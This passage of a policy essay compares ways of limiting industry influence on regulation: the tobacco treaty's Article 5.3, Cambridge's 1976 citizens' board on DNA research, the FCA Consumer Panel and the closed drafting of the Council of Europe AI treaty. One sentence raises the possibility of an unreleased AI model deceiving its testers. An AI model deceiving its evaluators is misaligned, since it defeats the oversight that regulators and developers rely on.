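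The Philippines has attracted the most criticism. Cruz (2025), in *‘Tobacco industry-friendly’ officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference*, reported that the government had ignored appeals from former cabinet secretaries about its choice of delegates. Génération Sans Tabac's *Delegations implicated in blocking WHO international negotiations* (2025) summarises an investigation by the news outlet The Examination, which found that Philippine delegates had played a decisive part in paralysing the previous conference. But a Philippine farmers' organisation says tobacco is a main source of income in nearly 20 provinces. An official who defends the growers may be acting for the cigarette companies, conscientiously representing some poor districts, or doing both.

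### What governments do at home

Governments implement Article 5.3 in widely different ways. The *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (2025), published by the anti-tobacco organisation GGTC, collects the rules they have adopted. Under Canada's guidance, which is among the more detailed, officials check for conflicts of interest before meeting a tobacco company, two of them attend, they listen without negotiating, and the government publishes a summary. Botswana goes further by requiring meetings to be held in public, and its law punishes breaches of the rules on partnerships and conflicts of interest with fines and prison. Australian officials must document their meetings but need not publish anything, and they face no statutory penalty. France funds an anti-smoking organisation that can take violators to court.

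The handbook's case studies include the Philippines, which wrote Article 5.3 into its civil service rules. Given what reporters found about its delegations, a written rule is evidently not enough to keep an industry out of policymaking.

The handbook records rules but not their results, which would be difficult to measure. A government willing to stop meeting tobacco companies is probably also willing to raise tobacco taxes and ban advertising, so if smoking then falls, it is very hard to say how much of the decline came from ending the meetings. The case for Article 5.3 rests mainly on what the industry did when it had access, and much less on any demonstrated effect of taking that access away.

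### The companies' objections

The legal objection is that businesses have a right to a hearing before governments regulate them. Politicians in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's main tobacco-growing state, talked of going to court if the conference shut them out again. At the national level, the objection has a fairly good answer. Governments apply Article 5.3 in accordance with their own law, so a country that guarantees affected businesses a hearing must still give them one, and the guidelines also recommend public hearings. Companies do lose private meetings, but that is a smaller loss than losing a hearing.

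Whether the exclusion is fair is a harder question. An Indian farmers' federation described growers as victims of decisions "taken without their voice". Filter's *WHO’s COP11 Will Threaten Tobacco Harm Reduction Behind Closed Doors* makes a similar complaint on behalf of people who vape, and objects that members of the public had to supply passport details and a letter of intent to register for the Geneva conference. The usual reply is to point to industry money. Cigarette manufacturers set up and run the International Tobacco Growers' Association, and Filter's owner and several of the consumer groups take tobacco-linked funding. That is a good reason to distrust the organisations, but not to ignore growers and vapers, who have a stake in the outcome whoever funds the groups that speak for them.

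Companies also warn that strict rules help smugglers. Philip Morris's Portuguese subsidiary said this about the 2025 proposals and added that governments would lose tax revenue. Governments have a separate agreement on the illicit trade and can get expertise from customs services or from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which the steering committee recommended as an observer in 2025. Still, a manufacturer knows things about its own supply chain that nobody else does. The INTERPOL episode suggests that governments will give up some expertise to avoid a compromised source. They may well be right to do so when choosing which tracking system to buy.

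The principle is easy to defend for cigarettes but looks weakest for newer products such as e-cigarettes. Britain's National Health Service tells smokers that vaping is substantially less harmful than smoking, so a company that makes money when smokers switch partly shares the health ministry's interests. Tobacco-control advocates answer that the companies use flavours and bright colours to hook teenagers, and that the biggest of them still sell cigarettes. That justifies a good deal of suspicion, but it does not make the conflict irreconcilable in the original sense. The conference nevertheless now also screens would-be observers for commercial interests in e-cigarettes.

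### Would the same rule suit AI companies?

Birhane and colleagues, who counted the 249 instances of capture mechanisms mentioned earlier, based their list of 27 mechanisms partly on research on tobacco, oil and drug companies. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms. Of these, 25 came from a collection the researchers had been sharing among themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Only 11 of the 100 articles contained none of the mechanisms.

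The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of their own collection and 3% of the Reuters sample. Because the study describes capture without measuring how much of it occurs, it can show that AI companies use some of the tobacco industry's tactics, but not that the tactics have worked as well for them. An Article 5.3 for AI would also not stop many of these tactics. Officials can end private meetings by refusing to meet a company, but the company can still exaggerate what its products do or interpret copyright law in its own favor.

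Birhane and colleagues draw milder lessons from other industries than the comparison with tobacco might suggest. They draw on tobacco research for binding rules on contact between officials and companies, enforced transparency, and protection of academic work from industry influence. They follow the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in advising regulators to bring in a wider range of interested parties, which adds people to the room without removing any. They accept that regulators should attend to industry's concerns as long as the public's come first. They concede that campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often fallen short. They turn to organised public pressure where capture is already well advanced.

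Unlike tobacco, AI does a lot of good. A health ministry can sensibly want cigarette sales to fall to zero, but hardly any government wants that for software that people use to write code, translate documents and read medical scans. AI rules therefore involve trade-offs that the companies can help to explain. Anyone who thinks that sufficiently advanced AI would probably kill everybody, and that nobody should build it, will see a conflict at least as irreconcilable as tobacco's. But that argument concerns only a few companies at the frontier, so it gives no reason to shut out a firm that makes software for radiologists.

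Developers also ask for some rules. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Philip Morris similarly supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, though rivals complained that the law would protect Philip Morris, the market leader. Governments can adopt a company's proposal without letting the company draft the rule.

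The most important difference is what governments need to find out. "We know very well what works and what doesn't," Filippos Filippidis, a tobacco-control researcher at Imperial College London, told Sassmannshausen. He is largely right about cigarettes. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces all reduce smoking, and officials can introduce them all without asking cigarette companies anything. Epidemiologists studied patients to work out that smoking causes lung cancer, while the companies kept their own research private. Nobody can yet say with the same confidence how to stop a capable AI model from deceiving its testers, and if an unreleased model has deceived them, its developer may be the only one who knows.

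A company that is alone in knowing about a danger can also hide it. The cigarette makers did, and outsiders got the proof only when courts opened the files decades later. If governments insisted on equally good proof before distrusting AI developers, they would be waiting until long after the damage. But refusing to meet a company doesn't uncover what it is hiding. For that, a government needs powers to demand information and to punish false answers. The tobacco guidelines also recommend these powers, which would be much easier to apply to AI than the ban on contact.

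Several of the other tobacco rules don't depend on an irreconcilable conflict either. A government could publish a summary of every meeting with an AI developer, send two officials to each one, refuse any text a company has drafted, and make its advisers declare their investments, and still listen to developers at length.

National delegations would probably be a bigger problem for AI than they are for tobacco. Cigarettes matter to the economies of some countries, but no government thinks its security depends on them. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, were among the three most common arguments against regulation that Birhane and colleagues found. A government that believes such warnings may defend its developers' position in a treaty negotiation even if no lobbyists are present.

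## Residents and consumers deliberating without scientists or firms

At the tobacco conferences, government delegates make the decisions. A rule-maker can also ask the people who would bear the risk, and admit the industry or profession concerned only to give evidence. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this in 1976, when it asked a board of residents whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) should carry out a new kind of genetic experiment in the city. Britain has a similar permanent body, the Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises its financial regulator. Neither body was given the power to make rules.

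### Cambridge's quarrel over DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy them. In the 1970s the bacterium was normally *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread disease. Scientists voluntarily halted some experiments and held a conference at Asilomar, California. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued safety guidelines. These ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure, and bacteria by how unlikely they were to survive outside the laboratory.

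*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) says that most of the scientists on the NIH's drafting panel already used the technique or planned to. The article appeared in the magazine of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that was campaigning on the issue. But a later history, *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), also describes the panel as mainly biomedical researchers.

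When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room, himself included, were laypeople. After a second hearing, the city council voted 5–4 to stop P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also told the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

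### Whom the city manager left out

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others had wanted biologists and geneticists, since the questions were technical. But the city had become involved only because scientists disagreed about the danger, and he doubted he could find a knowledgeable scientist who had not already taken a side. He also mentioned the problem of scientists controlling experiments in which they had an interest.

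Sullivan was therefore trying to keep out the critics as well as the researchers. The tobacco conferences, by contrast, let anti-smoking campaigners attend as observers.

The nine members were all residents but hardly a random sample. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists two doctors (one a specialist in infectious diseases), a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, another former councillor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, associate director of a programme in urban, social and environmental policy at Tufts University. One of the doctors, the city's health commissioner, began as chairman but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The board advised the health commissioner, so he would have been voting on advice to himself. That left eight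 voting members, chaired by Daniel Hayes, the former mayor.

Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so Sullivan didn't entirely succeed in avoiding partisans.

### Hearing the experts and then sending them away

Sullivan gave the board two months, and it took more than four. Members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God's Law’*. The witnesses included NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. *A Controversy On Tape*, another history of the period, describes the members cross-examining experts for and against. The board could also request laboratory plans and safety committee reports from the universities and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants.

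Scientists played a large part in the evidence stage but had no part in deciding what to recommend. They could also campaign outside the proceedings. Harvard's Walter Gilbert, later a Nobel laureate, recalled setting up counters in the street and bringing council representatives to see the laboratories.

The board thought its composition had made a difference. In its report, which Scheffler quotes, the board wrote that an "empathy factor", meaning concern that the universities might lose money or researchers if the city banned the work, was never an issue in the deliberations. Leaving such worries aside was reasonable, since the board's task was to judge the danger to public health. But its composition also meant that nobody in the closed sessions had personal experience of what a new restriction would do to a genetics laboratory.

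The board treated itself as a kind of citizens' court and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. The Economist's *One city's concern* reported that the board concluded nobody properly knew the risks or the benefits. The board still agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra precautions, so it can't have applied its standard of proof literally.

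### What the city added to the federal rules

The council adopted nearly all of the board's proposals by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went beyond the federal guidelines in several ways:

| | NIH guidelines | Cambridge ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with federal funding | Anyone doing the research in the city |
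| Main penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure of the laboratory |
| Bacteria used in P3 laboratories | Weakened "EK2" strains for some experiments | EK2 or weaker strains for all experiments |
| Experiments needing more than P3 and EK2 | Some allowed | Banned |
| Each institution's safety committee | Required | Required, with a technicians' representative and an outside resident whom the city had approved |
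| City oversight | None | A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee |

Institutions also had to train all laboratory staff, test their altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any of the bacteria were living in workers' intestines. If a worker developed an unusual illness, the institution had to investigate and tell the city.

The board chose most of this from experts' proposals. Hayes told Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, that the additional rules came from other groups' reports, and that the EK2 requirement began with a University of Michigan study. Choosing among proposals is a more modest achievement than designing a safety regime, but it is also more realistic to ask of laypeople. The residents also wanted the federal government to extend the guidelines to private companies and keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could trace illnesses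 that took years to appear.

The Cambridge result is useful evidence about exclusion. With tobacco, it is hard to separate the effect of excluding the industry from the strictness of the governments that excluded it. In Cambridge, Mayor Vellucci wanted a total ban and the council had split almost evenly over a pause, but a board with no recombinant DNA researchers unanimously let the research continue. Vellucci's proposed ban failed on the night of the final vote. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci then voted for the ordinance and filed an affidavit to record how much he disliked it.

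### What scientists said before and after

Before the board existed, many scientists worried about laypeople getting involved. Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH's advisory committee, warned of "brush fires" if communities helped decide what was hazardous. Henry Rosovsky, a Harvard dean, had already called the risks "entirely acceptable", according to Sadowsky's *Rosovsky Tries to Ease Fears About Recombinant-DNA Lab*. But Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, told Cramer that a citizens' committee was a proper way to reach a decision.

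Scientists on both sides of the dispute later praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said that it had educated itself well and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. Maxine Singer of the NIH, who had helped to raise the alarm about the technique in 1973, said the report should quiet doubts about whether the public could handle complex technical issues. Her talk appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

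Meselson's one reservation was about the EK2 rule. He thought a P3 laboratory combined with weakened bacteria would be safe enough even for P4 experiments, and he didn't believe any of the other 12 NIH-funded sites required it. Hayes replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the rule added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher".

That looks too optimistic. According to Singer's talk, some permitted experiments were already impossible because approved bacteria or suitable laboratories weren't available. Soon after the ordinance passed, David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that it forbade work that was "legal by NIH" standards. The city's new health commissioner conceded that many biologists felt severely handicapped, but answered that if suitably safe organisms didn't exist, scientists had a reason to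 create them. The board may have heard all this in testimony and decided the caution was worth it. But its chairman's remark suggests that the board underestimated the burden, and a researcher commenting on a draft could have pointed that out without joining the deliberations.

The wait also held back research. The council extended its original three-month halt twice, so it lasted about seven months. Harvard's P3 laboratory wasn't finished, but MIT had P3 laboratories ready to use. In *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira found many Harvard professors still bitter, partly because a University of California group had made a discovery that Harvard researchers said they could have pursued.

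Harvard, which had been shut out of a city board, meanwhile lobbied in Washington for a federal law that would override stricter local rules. A congressional committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill, but Congress never passed the legislation.

Companies came to see some advantages in the city's rules. Biogen, a biotechnology firm choosing a site in 1980, preferred Cambridge partly because neighbouring towns had not yet debated the issue and might adopt worse rules. It then worked closely with the city on a revised ordinance, which the council passed 8–1 in 1981. Biogen's president said the text held "no surprises". Scheffler argues that predictable local rules helped the industry to grow there. The rules evidently didn't drive the industry away, but they can't have been the main attraction, because Biogen's advisers insisted on being near Harvard and MIT.

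### A permanent panel for consumers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of nearly 42,000 British financial firms. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended, it must maintain a Consumer Panel to represent consumers' interests. The law also requires panels for practitioners, the people and firms that the FCA regulates. The FCA Practitioner Panel represents the industry generally, and other panels cover smaller businesses, financial markets and stock-exchange listings.

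Firms do not sit on the Consumer Panel, but they still take part in rule-making. The panel and the firms advise the Financial Conduct Authority separately, much as parties to a mediation can meet the mediator separately. Unlike a mediator, the Authority makes the decision.

The FCA appoints the Consumer Panel's members and chair, but the Treasury must approve the chair's appointment or dismissal. This gives the chair some protection if the FCA dislikes the panel's advice. Members must be consumers or represent consumers' interests, and the FCA must ensure that people who use financial services outside business are fairly represented.

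Someone who receives pay from the FCA, the Treasury, the Bank of England or two related regulators is disqualified from serving unless the Treasury makes an exemption. Nothing in these provisions disqualifies a person for having worked in a bank, and although an authorised firm can't count as a consumer, its former employee can. Financial Planning Today's *New chair of FCA Financial Services Consumer Panel* lists the financial industry and compliance among the members' backgrounds, alongside consumer advice, campaigning and journalism. It reported the appointment of Chris Pond, a former government minister, as chair.

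The Act does not set a budget for the Panel. The FCA funds it from fees charged to the firms it regulates, so the industry ultimately finances the consumers' advisers, but the regulator controls the money. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, can contribute when the Panel advises on its work.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel's main advantage over an ordinary consumer group is early access. According to its website, FCA staff can discuss developing proposals with the Panel before the FCA's board makes a final decision. An objection may be easy to accommodate at that point, whereas officials have usually settled on an approach by the time of a public consultation. But the Panel has no right to see unpublished drafts under the provisions that create it. Staff can choose what to show it and when, and a panel that wants to keep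 seeing confidential proposals can't use them to rouse the public. The Panel describes itself as neither a campaigning nor a lobbying group.

The FCA must consider what the Panel tells it and must publish responses "from time to time". It needn't agree, answer every point or meet a deadline.

The history of the FCA's Consumer Duty shows how hard it is to tell what difference the Panel's advice makes. The Panel argued for years that financial firms should owe their customers a duty of care. In 2022 the FCA adopted a rule requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which took effect for most products in July 2023. This moved a long way towards the Panel's position, though the FCA chose its own wording and decided against giving customers a right to sue over breaches. Other consumer groups had also campaigned for a duty of care, and in 2021 Parliament had ordered the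 FCA to consult on one. The Panel therefore can't take sole credit for the rule, though it may have kept the idea under discussion inside the FCA in the years before Parliament acted.

### What each body could find out

The Cambridge board had months to study one question. Its members met the experts, chose what to ask and could put one side's claims to the other. The Consumer Panel has to follow everything from mortgages to pensions, and relies much more on the FCA's staff, on research and on its members' own experience. It usually learns what firms think from the regulator or published documents, without being able to question the firms as the board questioned Harvard's biologists.

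But because the Panel is permanent, it can remember what a firm or official promised five years ago. Cambridge almost immediately lost much of what its board had learned, because the city appointed none of the board's members to the new Biohazards Committee. Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that in December 1977 the committee was asking three former board members what it was supposed to do. By 1979 the committee had too few members to function. The city had also accidentally repealed its DNA rules in 1978, which came to light when Biogen wrote to ask about moving there.

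A city that wanted residents to judge an AI system could copy the board's method fairly easily. The one serious difficulty would be checking the developer's claims. Wald and other opponents of Harvard's laboratory worked in the same field as its supporters, and some worked at the same university, so they could tell the board when a reassuring claim had little evidence behind it. Critics of an unreleased AI model may never have used it, so a board could hear both sides and still have only the developer's word for what the model does. It would need independent testers to examine the model before the hearings began, and the legal power to require this. The Cambridge board could only ask for information, but the universities it asked badly wanted its approval.

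### Who steers the laypeople, and who listens to them

The usual objection to lay bodies is that whoever briefs them can steer them. A resident who has never heard of a host bacterium needs someone to explain it, and may find a confident or frightening witness more persuasive than a careful one. Waddell (1990), in *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process*, argues that emotional appeals played a vital part in the Cambridge case, but considers them legitimate in such decisions.

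Park and Thacher answer that politicians don't understand the science either. Politicians decide which experts to believe by looking at what each has at stake and how well each stands up to questioning, and residents can do the same. This argument is persuasive where experts disagree in public. Park and Thacher credit the board's critical approach partly to pressure from dissenting local scientists. Without those scientists, the board might have heard only reassurance in its 75 hours of testimony.

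The Consumer Panel is more vulnerable to this problem because the organisation it is supposed to challenge also appoints it, funds it and supplies much of its information. Commissioning its own research helps, as does having members who already know the industry, which is a reasonable argument for including a former banker.

Another complaint is that officials can ignore the advice. Cambridge's council could reject the board's report, and the FCA can reject the Panel's views after considering them. Making the advice binding would give unelected people legal power, so publishing it is probably the better remedy. Vellucci could have pushed more easily for his ban if the board's report had stayed private. The FCA would have a stronger duty to respond if it had to answer each major recommendation by a fixed date and before adopting the rule.

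It is also unclear whom these people represent. Sullivan picked the Cambridge board himself, and even Park and Thacher, who admired it, warned that his method would work only when the officials in charge chose well. Random selection would reduce that dependence, but it would also give up the infectious-disease specialist and the engineer, who were presumably useful in discussions of microbes and ventilation. The Consumer Panel has a similar problem, because the person best able to criticise a draft rule on pension transfers is unlikely to be a typical pension saver.

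Cambridge could accept an unrepresentative board because nine elected councillors made the final decision in public, and residents could vote them out. The FCA's board is appointed, and so is the panel that represents consumers to it. An AI regulator that set up a lay panel would probably be in the FCA's position, so it would have more need than Cambridge did to show how it chose the members and what it did with their advice.

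## The Council of Europe AI treaty: drafting by governments alone

When governments drafted the first binding international treaty on AI, they kept out both AI companies and the human-rights groups that wanted those companies regulated. The city manager in Cambridge had similarly tried to keep both DNA researchers and critics of the research off the review board.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, produced the treaty. It is separate from the European Union, although the EU joined the negotiations. Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States also took part, without a vote. Governments that join the treaty promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

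### From open meetings to a drafting group

Between 2019 and 2021 an expert committee worked out what an AI treaty might contain. Civil-society observers took part in all its meetings, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). Three members of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group that had been one of those observers, wrote the article, so they weren't neutral. But Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the later negotiations, also said that civil society, academics and industry had been extensively involved.

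The negotiations began in 2022 under a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose full meetings, or plenaries, were open to approved companies and campaign groups. The attendance list in the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) shows that Meta sent five people to the September plenary, while Microsoft, IBM and the German government sent one each. Google and Apple could have attended but sent nobody.

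At that meeting the committee set up a group to draft the treaty and limited it to "potential Parties", meaning the governments that might join, plus the EU. The list of decisions is dated 23 September 2022, but the news site Euractiv did not report the decision until January 2023.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended as an observer for business, wrote in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States had proposed the closed group and that Canada and the United Kingdom had spoken in favour. The official minutes do not name the country that proposed it.

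There is less evidence about motive. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Euractiv article which reported that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September plenary partly supports this. It records that some unnamed delegations wanted a smaller drafting group and wanted to withhold even a description of the draft from the public until they had agreed on its main elements.

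ICC also said that the committee had never formally approved the proposal and that the minutes wrongly presented it as approved. Euractiv's anonymous sources said American pressure on the secretariat was to blame. The list of decisions is dated the last day of the meeting, so officials probably didn't add the decision months later, but some delegates may not have realised what they were agreeing to.

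### The protests and the chair's answer

Six organisations, including CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to Schneider to complain and asked to join the drafting group or at least watch it in silence. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January plenary records that four member countries sympathised. According to ICC, delegations including Slovenia and Austria spoke up for outside expertise, but the UK and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, and everyone else agreed.

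The United States got most of the blame for the exclusion, but it had no vote. European governments could have reversed the decision in January but chose to keep it.

Schneider argued that the Council of Europe often involved outsiders in treaty negotiations without admitting them to every discussion. He also pointed out that the first draft already used ideas from the earlier, more open committee. He promised a plenary before and after each meeting of the drafting group. Everyone would receive the new text within a few days, with reasons for the changes, and could propose different wording. Companies and campaigners would therefore still give evidence and review drafts, while governments wrote the text and made the decisions.

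This was a more generous arrangement than the tobacco treaty's, but it left long gaps. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* reported in June 2023 that governments planned four or five informal drafting meetings and expected only one more plenary before adopting the text. The timetable slipped and the committee met four more times, but the informal meetings went ahead in between. Council of Europe records show that when the committee met in December, it set aside two days for the drafting group and then two for the plenary.

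Observers could at least see the text change. The committee published drafts in February, July and December 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. But a published draft doesn't show who asked for a change or what they gave up to get it, which campaigners need to know to put pressure on the right government.

EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) describes a July 2023 letter in which civil-society groups regretted that governments had also excluded participants from the Council of Europe's own bodies. In October, several members of the US Congress sent the State Department a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2023), that asked it to support full participation by civil society but did not ask for companies to be readmitted.

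CAIDP had a good answer to Schneider's appeal to established practice. It agreed that the Council of Europe had looked to its 2001 cybercrime treaty as a precedent for closed drafting, but said that the Council had updated its privacy treaty in an open process that included civil society. The Council could evidently have chosen an open process for the AI treaty too.

When the treaty opened for signature, the Council's secretary general praised the "open and inclusive approach by which it was drafted", as Irish Tech News reported. That fairly describes the earlier expert committee and the written consultations, but it is an odd description of a drafting group that admitted only governments and the EU.

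### Would the treaty bind companies?

The fiercest argument was over whether the treaty should cover everyone who develops or uses AI, including private companies, or only public bodies such as police forces and welfare offices.

Accounts of the first draft conflict. Statewatch says it covered only AI operated by the public sector, while ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says it also covered private activities. The official minutes support ICC's account. They describe general principles for AI followed by additional requirements for the public sector, and record that some delegations wanted to concentrate on public authorities. Neither detail would make much sense if the draft had covered only the public sector.

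According to Euractiv, the United States wanted from the start to exclude companies from the treaty's scope, with support from the UK, Canada and Israel. The EU opposed this. By June 2023 the US had refined its proposal so that the treaty would apply only to public bodies unless a government declared that it would apply to companies too.

This "opt-in" would have reversed the usual arrangement, in which a treaty applies in full unless a government publicly declares an exception. The American proposal would have let a government spare its companies by saying nothing. Euractiv reported that the secretariat tolerated the idea because it wanted as many countries as possible to join. An anonymous source suggested that the Council of Europe also hoped for American money to promote the treaty.

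The dispute stalled the talks in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) says that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reports that Canada, Japan and the UK still backed the United States at the final round in March.

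The EU wanted a narrower treaty in other respects. The European Commission's efforts to align the text with the EU's AI Act led to broad exceptions for national security, defence and law enforcement, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. The EU could be strict on companies because its AI Act was going to bind them anyway. A broad treaty would have added little to the EU's burden and would have pushed other countries towards similar rules.

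The governments settled on a compromise, which ministers adopted in May 2024. Under Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private activity, they must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying its principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". They must declare which they have chosen.

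The result is stronger than the opt-in, because a government can't meet its obligations by ignoring companies, but weaker than full coverage, because "appropriate measures" is very vague. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. It urged member countries to apply the treaty fully to companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

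The declarations so far vary. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has promised other appropriate measures without saying what they are.

These declarations appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which in late October 2026 listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories. All five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay away had signed. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, formally agreeing on 15 May 2026 to be bound by it. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so all three member ratifications are still needed.

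The compromise therefore persuaded the Americans to sign but has not yet bound them to anything. They don't have to choose between the two ways of dealing with companies unless they ratify the treaty.

### The companies' part in the exemption

Companies were outside the drafting group, and several governments inside it argued for an exemption that companies would welcome. Companies may have prompted them to do so, but the governments' position alone does not show this.

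On 24 January 2024, during the deadlocked plenary, three American technology trade groups, including SIIA, lobbied Secretary of State Antony Blinken by letter to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty (SIIA, 2024). They argued that American legislators should decide how to regulate AI, and that Europe had a habit of singling out American firms. They cited the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which five of the six companies then facing special obligations were American.

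But the letter can't be the source of the American position, because Euractiv reported that the government had held it since the talks began, more than a year before the letter. Companies may have lobbied for it privately before then, though that is a guess. The government also had its own reasons for the position, so it wasn't necessarily acting for the industry. Congress was still debating AI laws, and American constitutional rights mostly restrain the government rather than private firms, so a human-rights treaty that covered only public bodies may have seemed natural to American lawyers.

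Excluding both companies and campaigners was also less even-handed than it looked. Governments decide at home what to tell their negotiators, and large companies usually have far better access to ministries there than human-rights groups do, so campaigners arguably lost more by being kept out of the drafting. Every signatory of the January complaint that Schneider named was a civil-society or professional body. Companies may have minded the exclusion less, or may have preferred to complain in private.

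Companies also continued to get information. ICC told its members that it would share the draft as it developed, so that they could decide together when to intervene. Campaign groups with observer status received the same texts, but few had lobbyists in Washington.

The open part of the process produced one outcome that suited industry. Companies worried that a proposed method for assessing AI risks might conflict with the AI Act. In January 2023, with Meta and Microsoft attending, the plenary decided to keep the method out of the treaty and make it non-binding. Schneider had proposed this partly because he thought the method and the treaty were each complicated enough to negotiate separately. Nobody can tell from the minutes whether the companies' presence affected this decision, or from Article 3 whether their absence affected that article.

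The drafters probably missed little technical knowledge by working without developers, because the treaty consists mostly of general principles such as transparency and accountability. Drafting such principles requires lawyers more than engineers. The risk-assessment method required practical knowledge of how companies build and use AI, so the committee planned a wider consultation for it.

### Why governments like to bargain in private

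The usual case for closed negotiations is that they make it easier to trade concessions. Suppose the EU would accept a looser clause on companies if the United States accepted stronger international monitoring. In an open session, human-rights groups would hear the EU's offer and American trade groups would hear the American one. Each could rouse opposition at home before either government had secured anything in return. In private, the negotiators can discuss the whole exchange and drop it if it doesn't work.

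Governments also find it easier to give up a position they have never announced. A minister who has publicly promised to exempt companies will look weak if the final text covers them. In closed talks, officials can also say they are unsure about a clause without the press reporting it. At the September 2022 meeting, several delegations linked the format of the talks to the need to "remain open" as negotiations went on, which may have been a diplomatic way of making this argument.

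But privacy is just as useful to a government that doesn't intend to compromise, because it can hold out for an unpopular exemption without explaining itself to voters. In Farrell and Gibbons's two-audience model, privacy makes a speaker more honest only if the speaker would want to mislead someone outside the room. If the reports are right about why the United States wanted private talks, the people it would have wanted to mislead included the public that the treaty was supposed to protect.

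The AI treaty is a poor test of whether secrecy helped, because much of the secrecy failed. By mid-2023, Euractiv had reported the main American demands and quoted the wording of the opt-in. Statewatch had published several governments' written comments on the first draft. The governments still reached a compromise despite this exposure. But they may have kept their actual concessions secret until the end, and the argument for privacy is mainly about those concessions.

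### What happened when the Federal Reserve's debates became public

Better evidence on secrecy and candour comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. For years its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held nearly word-for-word transcripts going back to the 1970s. The Fed soon agreed to publish the transcripts after a five-year delay, and then extended the policy to future meetings.

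Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would no longer raise half-formed ideas. Economists have been able to test this warning because the change took members by surprise and the records of what they said before and after it are now available.

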